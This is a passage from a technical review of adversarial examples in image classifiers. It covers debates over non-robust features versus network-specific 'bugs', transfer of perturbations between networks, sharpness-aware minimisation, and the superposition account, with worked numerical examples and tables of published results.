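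A network that relies on such patterns should sometimes make mistakes even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images that robust models classify better than standard models, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features that are associated with the wrong class. This supports the claim that standard networks use these features on unaltered photographs.

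Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example need not exploit a useful feature, and note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a linear model that is vulnerable even though there are no non-robust features for it to learn. Each training example has one informative coordinate and d others that contain only noise. A predictor built from these examples can't pick up the informative coordinate without also picking up some of their noise.

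With a single training example, d = 100,000 and a signal variance of 1,000, the leftover noise changes the prediction for a new input by about 0.3, where the labels have a standard deviation of 1. The noise in that input is a vector of length about 316. An attacker can change the prediction by 1 with a perturbation of length only 3.2 if it is aligned with the leftover noise, even though that direction is unrelated to the label.

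### Whether the features help outside supervised learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They argued that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. The last three don't use labels, so Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each network and tested it on ordinary images.

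They divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images, and took the worst result of the four methods:

| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised learning. The low scores could also result from how the non-robust dataset is built. Each image looks like x₀ but has the label of x. A method that learns without labels will mostly represent what is visible, which is x₀. Even if it learned to recognise those objects perfectly, the linear classifier on top would have to predict labels unrelated to them. So the low scores show that these methods don't pick up the faint patterns when something more prominent is present. The patterns could still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas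 and colleagues' definition requires.

The same paper's results on transfer are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. If the vulnerability came from the data alone, the training method should matter less. Apparently the training objective helps determine which patterns in the data a network learns, and an attack on one set of patterns has little effect on a network that learned another.

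### Why the robust dataset gives so little protection

In Crawford and colleagues' replication, adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, while ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 2.0%. Li and colleagues had similarly found that a network trained on one of their robust datasets kept only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They inferred that the data can't be the only source of the vulnerability, since a network trained only on supposedly robust features should then be robust.

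One possible explanation for the gap is that adversarial training also protects against attacks that involve no useful feature, while training on the robust dataset doesn't. Crawford and colleagues tested this by checking whether each successful perturbation also affected other networks trained in the same way, as it should if it changes a shared feature. At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful perturbations against the network trained on the robust dataset also affected the other networks. The network was therefore failing mostly because of changes to shared features, so these features must have become non-robust again.

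Crawford and colleagues used this network as the filter for a second dataset to see what it had learned. The new images looked like their starting images, much as images filtered through a standard network do. If the network relied on robust features, they should have resembled the classes in their labels, as the images in the first robust dataset did. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the measurement.

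Their explanation is that robust features are made up of non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had proposed that networks respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An image of a whole dog still contains those parts, so a network can learn to depend on only a few of them. Filtering the images can therefore change what they contain, but it can't control how the next network combines those features.

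If this is right, the robust dataset supports a weaker claim than the one Ilyas and colleagues drew from it. Removing some patterns from the images does make a network more robust to small perturbations. But whether a feature is robust depends partly on how the network computes it, so a dataset can't transfer all of one network's robustness to another network trained on it.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations

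A linear classifier shows how a network can learn the right labels from images that seem to be mislabelled. Suppose there are two classes, and an existing classifier scores images along a direction u of length 1. We give each of N images xₙ a random target tₙ, either +1 or −1, and move the image a distance ε along u towards that target. A new linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero. Its first step of gradient descent makes them proportional to

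Σ tₙ(xₙ + εtₙu) = Σ tₙxₙ + Nεu

The perturbations all add up in the direction u because tₙ² is always 1, while the images have random signs and mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image is typically at a Euclidean distance of about 14 from the average image. With 50,000 images and the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the images sum to a vector of length about 3,100 and the perturbations to one of length 25,000. The new classifier therefore learns mainly the direction that the old one used.

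If each target is instead the opposite of the true label, the images add up to a misleading signal rather than cancelling out. This may be why networks learn less from shifted targets than from random ones.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved results of this kind for a network with one hidden layer, trained on images that are all perpendicular to one another. In this setting, various perturbations, including ones that change only a few pixels, contain enough information about the classes for a new network trained on them to generalise. Under mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary matches that of a normally trained one except in certain regions.

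*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, drops the assumption that images are perpendicular to one another, which does not hold for photographs. It proves that, for any data distribution, a sufficiently wide two-layer network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples gives the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled images. The proof covers two-class problems in which only the first layer is trained.

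These theorems explain why the relabelling experiments succeed, but they also mean that we learn less about photographs from that success. A perturbation computed from a trained network reflects what the network learned from its training images, so it will contain class information under very general conditions, even if the images don't contain a special set of faint patterns.

### Why gradient descent prefers weak patterns

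Li and Li (2025) proved in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent trains a network to classify by faint patterns even when obvious ones would also work. In their model, an image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak feature that looks like noise. A two-layer convolutional network could reach almost perfect accuracy using either feature.

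Early in training, the network's weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of that weight times the sum of the cubes of the feature's strengths across the patches. In one of Li and Li's simulations, one patch has a strong feature of strength 2 and fifteen have a weak feature of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the strong feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the weak one. The weight on the weak feature therefore grows faster, and its lead widens as it increases. Once the weak feature is enough to classify the training images, the loss is nearly flat and the weight on the strong feature stops growing.

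Li and Li prove that the resulting network classifies ordinary images well but almost always fails under a suitable perturbation. The perturbation replaces the weak feature of the true class with that of another class. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would transfer to any network trained on such data.

In the simulation, the model also learns the weak feature first under adversarial training. The attack's budget of 1.2 is enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 but not one of strength 2, so after about 150 passes through the data, the weak feature stops growing and the strong one becomes dominant. Robust accuracy, which had stayed at zero until then, begins to rise.

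How much this explains depends on whether photographs fit the assumptions. If the strong feature had a strength of 3, its sum would be 27, and standard training would favour it from the start. Li and Li also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and two digit datasets, and standard networks learned mostly non-robust features. But they used another standard network to help define those features, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

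*Feature Averaging* (2024) traces adversarial examples to a different bias of gradient descent. When a class contains several clusters of images, each with its own feature, the network learns an average of the features instead of a separate detector for each. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half in each class, with perpendicular centres at a distance of 1 from the origin. A classifier that adds the features of one class and subtracts those of the other classifies every centre correctly, but its boundary is only 0.1 from each of them. With a separate detector for each cluster, the boundary could be 0.71 away. Each feature is robust by itself, but the network becomes vulnerable by adding them together.

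### The cost of giving up non-robust features

If non-robust features are useful, a network that ignores them should be less accurate on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this trade-off for two classes that each follow a normal distribution. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variances in the two directions are 1 and 0.01. Each average is one standard deviation from zero in both directions, so the two directions predict the class equally well. The most accurate classifier has weights of 1 and 10, because it must amplify the low-variance direction to use it fully.

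They prove that adversarial training leads the classifier to act as if the variances were larger and more nearly equal. For one setting of their formula, the results are:

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Distance from class average to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 0.20 |
| Robust | (0.84, 0.73) | 86.1% | 0.82 |

The robust classifier is six points less accurate, but its decision boundary is four times as far away. Its gradient is also closer to the direction from one class average to the other, at an angle of 35° instead of 79°. This would help explain why perturbations of adversarially trained models look more like the target class. It also agrees with the finding in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features.

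In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (April 2026) looked for the same trade-off in five medical classification tasks, with images including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and microscope slides of tissue. They repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing.

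They also trained networks adversarially and tested them on ordinary images and on images with artificial defects such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. All the figures are averages of the accuracy on each class:

| Task | Training | Ordinary images | Images with defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
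| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five tasks, discouraging non-robust features lowered performance on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. On most tasks it raised performance on images with defects by 8 to 33 points, although pneumonia was an exception. The patterns that standard networks use therefore seem fragile in general, not only when an attacker targets them.

The study extends Ilyas and colleagues' results well beyond photographs of animals and vehicles, but leaves some of the same questions open. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so leakage could account for part of the accuracy. Adversarial training also changes more than the choice of features, so the features it discards may not explain the whole loss in accuracy. All the images were 32 × 32 pixels, and the training data contained no examples of the defects.

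### Features that have no location

A non-robust feature can be spread across many pixels. In the example with 2,500 faint values, the information is in their sum, and no small group of pixels contains much of it. StrAttack's claim to reveal the origins of adversarial examples, however, assumes that the features behind them are in particular parts of the image.

Suppose a classifier adds the two features from that example with equal weight. For a typical image with y = +1, the strong feature contributes 1 and the faint sum contributes 0.89, so the score is 1.89. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.01 lowers the strong feature by only 0.02 but lowers the faint one by 2.24, which is enough to change the label. The sparsest attack instead moves the strong feature from one end of its range to the other, which lowers the score by 2 and also changes the label. A map of this sparse perturbation would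 mark the one robust feature in the image but not the feature that makes the classifier vulnerable to invisible changes.

If the classifier used only the faint sum, a sparse attack would have to change some of the faint values. Changing any 20 of them from mid-grey to black would bring a typical score to zero. An attack that minimizes the number of changes would choose the values that random noise had made brightest, because turning those black lowers the sum the most. The location of the perturbation would then reflect only the noise in that image, not the classifier.

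Li and Li's model leads to a similar result for patches. The perturbation in their theorem changes every patch with a weak feature and no patch with a strong one, so it would cover the noisy background but not the cat's ear. A group-sparse attack could change fewer patches by changing each one more, but the weak patches are interchangeable, so its choice among them would be largely arbitrary.

There is some evidence that real perturbations are spread out in this way. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that they lie mostly outside the directions in which the training images vary most, and the remaining directions generally involve pixels all over the image. The study could not confirm that patterns along these remaining directions predict the label, so it doesn't establish that the patterns are non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

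The theorem that even few-pixel perturbations contain class information concerns what a network can learn from a whole dataset of such perturbations, so it does not necessarily favour sparse attacks. The perturbation of a single image could reveal almost nothing about the feature, just as one of the 2,500 faint values reveals almost nothing about the label.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that if a method for explaining a network's decisions favours explanations that make sense to people, it may hide features that affect those decisions but look meaningless. A group-sparsity penalty can hide these features too, because it removes weak changes.

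Some non-robust features may still have a location in the image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that they are parts of visible objects. If so, a sparse perturbation could fall on a dog's nose because the network depends too heavily on noses. But as with the goose's head, the perturbation's location alone would not show how robustly the network used that part of the image.

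## Perturbations that carry no feature of the data

The relabelling experiments show that standard attacks overwrite patterns that predict the label, but they do not show that every adversarial perturbation does so. A network might also respond strongly to a pattern unrelated to any class, because of its random starting weights or noise in its training images. Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits such a response without adding or removing any useful feature.

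If a perturbation changes a useful feature, we can learn about photographs as well as the network from its structure. The structure of a bug reflects one particular set of weights, and the same network retrained from a new random start would have different weak spots.

### Fooling one network but not its copies

Suppose every network trained on some task scores an image x by (s + p)·x. The vector s predicts the label and is the same in all the networks, while p is an accident of training that differs from one to the next. Let s have length 1 and each p length 2, with all of them perpendicular, and take an image that every network gives a score of 1. Here are three perturbations that bring the attacked network's score to zero:

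| Direction of the change | Length needed | Score from a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Along s | 1 | 0 |
| Along p | 0.5 | 1 |
| Along s + p (the shortest) | 0.45 | 0.8 |

A change along s alters a feature that every network uses, while a change along p is a bug. The shortest perturbation combines changes along both s and p.

An attacker with a single network sees only the sum of s and p, but one with several networks can separate them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a ResNet18 called f on CIFAR-10, and then ten more networks fᵢ from new random starting weights. He used projected gradient descent to minimise

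L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the correct label. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct answer. He then tried the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the attack:

| Budget | Attack | Fools f | New network also gives the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
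| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The ℓ2 budget is five times the usual one, but the ℓ∞ budget is standard. So nearly every image had a perturbation within the standard ℓ∞ budget that fooled one network but almost never fooled another of the same design.

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted targets, in which every image gets the label of the next class. He measured how often the new network gave test images their correct label, and how often it gave them the next class's label instead:

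| Budget | Attack | Correct label | Next class's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞ | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 | Ordinary | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When trained on mislabelled pictures with Nakkiran's perturbations, the network learned what a person would learn from those pictures, such as calling a dog by the next class's name. It learned almost nothing about the correct labels from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 7.8% with shifted targets and 11.3% with random ones, about the rate for guessing.

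Nakkiran showed that overfitting can create bugs in a deep network even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The dataset consisted of all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, perturbations of 0.01 made it fail on almost every test image. The experiment doesn't show that overfitting creates the bugs found in networks trained on photographs.

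### The reply

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results but argued that fixing a network's bugs would not be enough to make it robust, because other adversarial examples come from useful features.

They also took the result as support for their own account of transfer. They had already found a link between transfer and learning across architectures, and Nakkiran's perturbations fit it, since the perturbations do not transfer and new networks learn nothing useful from them.

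Engstrom and colleagues added that networks trained on shifted targets learn the faint patterns better than the visible objects. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary attacks agree with this under the ℓ2 budget, but under the ℓ∞ budget the visible objects had more influence, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Which signal has more influence seems to depend on the attack.

Both sides therefore agree that bugs and feature-based examples exist. But Nakkiran needed an extra term in the loss to produce bugs reliably, so his experiment doesn't show how often ordinary attacks produce them.

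### Sorting the results of an ordinary attack

Crawford and colleagues tried to answer this in January 2026. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starts and averaged the copies' output probabilities. They then compared the average for the original image, P, with the average for the adversarial example, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) ), where M = (P + Q)/2

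The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. Confident networks produce larger distances, so Crawford and colleagues divided each distance by the average distance between ordinary images from the original class and ordinary images from the adversarial class. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely changed the copies' probabilities, and a score of 1 means it changed them as much as replacing the picture with one from the adversarial class.

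Suppose there are two classes and the copies give every ordinary image a 95% probability of belonging to its correct class. The normal distance between the classes is then 0.845, and the scores work out as follows:

| Copies' probability for the correct class, after the attack | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.845 | 1 |

Requiring a score below 0.10 is thus a strict test for a bug. A perturbation can score above 0.10 without fooling the copies, as in the middle row, where they still give the correct label.

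The method assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same features and differ only in their quirks. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that retrained networks, especially convolutional ones, have very similar decision boundaries. They expect the assumption to fail where performance varies a lot between training runs, and they think adversarial examples based on bugs and those based on features probably lie on a continuum.

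They tested the idea with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. A network trained this way should still recognise a real feature after such a change. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time after a random change, and only 4.5% returned to their original label. Of the non-transferring examples made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% returned to their original label. This is good evidence that the two extremes differ in kind, but it does not show how to classify an ordinary example with an intermediate score.

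These are the shares of successful examples that scored below 0.10 for three CIFAR-10 networks, all under a targeted ℓ∞ attack with 100 steps. The middle column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method explained below:

| Budget | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
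| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

For a standard network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255.

Crawford and colleagues interpret the decline as a switch, in which weak attacks mostly exploit bugs and stronger attacks change non-robust features once the budget is large enough. But the numbers could look much the same without a switch. In the example with s and p, the shortest perturbation leaves a copy's score at 0.8, but one five times as long in the same direction brings it to zero. The short perturbation would look like a bug and the long one like a change to a feature, even though both contain the same mixture. The budget grows eightfold between 1/255 and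 8/255, which is more than the fivefold increase in this example.

The percentages also describe different sets of images. At 1/255, the standard network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, so the 64.3% applies only to the minority that were easiest to attack. The percentage at 8/255 applies to nearly all the images.

The 0.2% at 8/255 means that an ordinary attack seldom ends on a bug, not that bugs are rare at that budget. Nakkiran found one for 98.6% of images with the same limit on a similar network. Crawford and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks seldom end on bugs because predictive features shape the loss most during training, so the gradient leads the attack towards those features.

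### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where the loss also stays low after any small change to them:

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v; x, y) ]

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the perturbation v applies to the weights rather than the image. The inventors of sharpness-aware minimization designed it to improve ordinary accuracy, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that it also makes networks more robust. In one comparison it raised accuracy on ordinary images from 76.0% to 78.7%, and robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual one. Adversarial training reached 57.5% robust accuracy, but only 64.2% on ordinary images.

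Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to more robust features. They analysed a linear classifier with one robust feature and many faint ones, and proved that sharpness-aware minimisation and adversarial training both increase the weight on the robust feature relative to the others. Sharpness-aware minimisation is predicted to increase this relative weight only slightly, by a factor of about 1 + ⅔ρ², or 6% when ρ is 0.3. Adversarial training with a budget of half the faint features' strength doubles it.

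Crawford and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation. At a perturbation size of 1/255, sharpness-aware minimisation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.5% to 79.1%. If we count every error as a successful attack, apparent bugs (examples scoring below 0.10) affected about 22% of all images on the standard network and 6% on the sharpness-aware one. Higher-scoring examples affected slightly more images on the sharpness-aware network, 15% against 12%, so the whole gain came from fewer apparent bugs. By 5/255, both networks were almost always wrong.

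They then measured the robustness of the features directly. They built perturbations from the copies' gradients alone, which should exclude the quirks of the network under test, and looked for the smallest that fooled it:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | SVHN, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.013 | 0.65 |
| Sharpness-aware | 0.38 | 0.013 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 0.051 | 1.03 |

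Adversarial training made the shared features about four times as hard to change on CIFAR-10, while sharpness-aware minimisation made no difference. Crawford and colleagues conclude that sharpness-aware minimisation protects against bugs but does not change how robust the features are.

The copies of the sharpness-aware network also had sharpness-aware training, which complicates the results. If this training also makes networks more alike, more perturbations would transfer between them and fewer would look like bugs. Perturbations built from the copies would also work better on the network under test, which could hide a real improvement in its features. Comparing how similar the networks were under each kind of training would help to settle this.

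Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few examples as they moved the image in random directions. The loss around the bug formed a narrow pit, so a slight change to the image was enough to undo the attack, while the loss around the feature-based example was about as smooth as around an ordinary photograph. This fits a proof by Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, that a flat loss implies robustness close to an image but not further away. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, so flattening the loss would not remove those examples.

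### What transfer can show about the cause

All this evidence relies on transfer between networks to tell bugs from features. We should expect perturbations to transfer between networks that share features, but also between networks that are similar in other ways. The copies in Crawford and colleagues' experiments have the same architecture, training images and training method as the original, so any weakness that comes from the architecture or the method would appear in all of them and be counted as a feature of the data.

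In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of different models and found that they lay close together in arbitrary directions, not just in adversarial ones. They also found that the adversarial examples around an image fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. If the boundaries nearly coincide everywhere, a perturbation that crosses one will often cross the other, regardless of why the boundaries lie where they do.

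More recent work finds that the causes of transfer are mixed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that transfer depended more on shared architecture for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and data for another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between closely related standard networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarially trained networks with different architectures were sensitive in similar image regions, and even a simple attack transferred between them about as well as one designed to transfer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) predicts transfer from how similarly two networks arrange their features internally.

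A perturbation can also fool two networks into different mistakes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, separated cases where the second network made the same mistake as the first from those where it chose another wrong class. Most were the same mistake, as one would expect if the perturbation contains a feature of that class. But in one test on STL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of object, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights made different mistakes on around 20% of images. Larger perturbations did not make such disagreements less common. Crawford and colleagues' score doesn't separate these cases, since it rises whenever the copies' output changes, even towards a class other than the target.

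Waseda and colleagues argue that features can also cause two networks to make different mistakes on the same image. They computed perturbations that made one network classify an image as one target class and a second network classify it as another, which worked on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, labelled with one target or the other. For a pair of ResNet-18s, accuracy on ordinary test images was between 50% and 59% with either set of labels, so each perturbation seems to have contained features of both classes. The results were less consistent for a ResNet-18 paired with a VGG-16. With the VGG-16's targets as labels, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, about chance. All the targets were random, so faint visible features may also have contributed to the accuracy.

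The 10.2% result suggests that failed transfer doesn't prove a perturbation is a bug. One architecture learned a great deal from the same images from which the other learned almost nothing. A perturbation may therefore fail to transfer because it changes a useful pattern that the second network never learned. Nakkiran's retraining test can't fully rule this out, because the new network had the same architecture as the networks his attack was designed not to fool, and it may have missed the same patterns.

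Waseda and colleagues also ran nearly the reverse of Nakkiran's experiment. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images and tested the perturbed images on a VGG-16. When the attack had to fool a DenseNet-121 as well, the number of images on which the VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 rose from 426 to 842. But the number on which the attack failed to fool the ResNet-18 itself rose from 414 to 1,988. This suggests that much of the success of ordinary attacks comes from patterns that other networks don't use. Those patterns could be bugs or features that only some networks learn.

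### Transfer of structured perturbations

Xu and colleagues tested how well StrAttack's perturbations transfer. They computed 1,000 targeted examples on Inception v3 and gave them to six other ImageNet networks, counting a success whenever the target was among a network's five highest-scoring classes:

| Attack | Inception v2 | Inception v4 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
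| Iterated fast gradient sign | 27% | 22% | 27% | 19% | 16% | 19% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 25% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| StrAttack | 28% | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% | 25% |

A random class would be in the top five 0.5% of the time, so some of StrAttack's perturbations contain something that other networks associate with the target. StrAttack also transferred better than the dense attacks in all but one case. Its perturbations were larger than Carlini–Wagner's, which may explain some of that advantage, but the iterated sign attack's perturbations were even larger and mostly transferred less well than StrAttack's.

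About three-quarters of StrAttack's examples failed even this lenient test, but that doesn't make them bugs. StrAttack's perturbations, like Carlini–Wagner's, are only just large enough to succeed. Waseda and colleagues found that such minimal perturbations hardly transfer, and often fail even on the same network 20 epochs before the end of its training. In the example with s and p, too, the shortest perturbation doesn't change the copy's answer, although it lies partly along the shared feature.

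Crawford and colleagues sorted only dense ℓ∞ perturbations, and nobody appears to have done the same for StrAttack's perturbations or any other sparse or grouped ones. A first step could be to add StrAttack's group penalty to Nakkiran's loss and see which patches change when the perturbation has to fool one network but not its copies. If the changed patches were still on the goose's head, we could not tell from a perturbation's location whether it exploits a feature of geese or a quirk of one network.

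## The explanation from overlapping internal features

Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers, called activations. Some researchers trace adversarial examples to the way these activations store features, meaning anything the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a dog's snout. They usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with 512 activations has room for 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, which is known as superposition, some of their directions must overlap.

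### Why a network stores more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list x of feature values into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction for feature i. Before the bias b and the ReLU, the restored value of feature i is its own value multiplied by Wᵢ·Wᵢ, which is about 1, plus the value of every other feature j multiplied by its overlap with feature i, Wᵢ·Wⱼ. The contribution from the other features is called interference.

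Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, so W = (1, −1). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the stored value is h = 0.8. The network correctly restores 0.8 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for the second. If both features have a value of 0.8, they cancel, so h = 0 and the network restores neither.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose they are independent, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when active. The alternative is to store only the first feature and always output the average for the second. Sharing has about a hundredth of the alternative's squared error if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, but four times its squared error if both are always active.

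Elhage and colleagues' networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other arrangements, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never lowers the loss, because nothing filters out the interference between features.

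### How interference adds up

Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Few are active at once, so a bias of −0.1 followed by a ReLU completely removes their interference on about 84% of the inputs where the target is absent. An attacker can change all 100 slightly at once, which almost never happens in ordinary data. Changing each by 0.02 moves the target's readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, ten times as far as changing the target itself by 0.02.

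The factor of ten depends on measuring an attack's size by its largest single change. The 100 changes together have a Euclidean length of 0.2, and a direct change of that length to the target would also move its readout by 0.2. The best ℓ2 attack combines the two and moves the readout only √2 (about 1.41) times as far as a direct change of the same length. More generally, if n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, overlap multiplies the effect of the best ℓ2 attack by √(n/m), so a tenfold gain would require 100 features per dimension.

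Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains, since there were good theories that didn't involve it.

Their attacks changed the features directly, but someone attacking an image can change only its pixels. Interference in one layer doesn't explain why changing each pixel by two brightness steps should shift so many features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect compounds because each layer passes its corrupted features to the next. Ten layers that each multiplied the perturbation by about 1.41 would together multiply it by about 32, but only if the directions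 of greatest amplification lined up from one layer to the next.

### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson and colleagues, first appeared in October 2025 and studied superposition in a classifier trained on a toy task. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The researchers could therefore recalculate the correct label after an attack and discard perturbations that had changed it. The network compresses the inputs into a vector h, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and scores each class c as w_c·h.

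To raise the score of class t relative to class s, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes the inputs for every class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_t − w_s)

This assumes that the network encodes each class in h along nearly the same direction it uses to read the class out, which was true of the trained networks.

Suppose there are three classes with one input each, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. The classes' directions in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). For the inputs (0.4, 0.5, 0), the scores are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.07, so the network correctly chooses class 2. The best perturbation towards class 1 changes the three inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so the input for class 3 changes most. Raising that input alone from 0 to 0.08 makes the network choose class 1, although the second input is still the largest. If the three directions were perpendicular,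 the third input would have no effect on the other two scores. The attacker could then switch the network from class 2 to class 1 only by making the first input larger than the second, which would also change the correct label.

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But for a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the features overlap. The success rates are better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy, which also counts ordinary mistakes, fell as the classes became more crowded:

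| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

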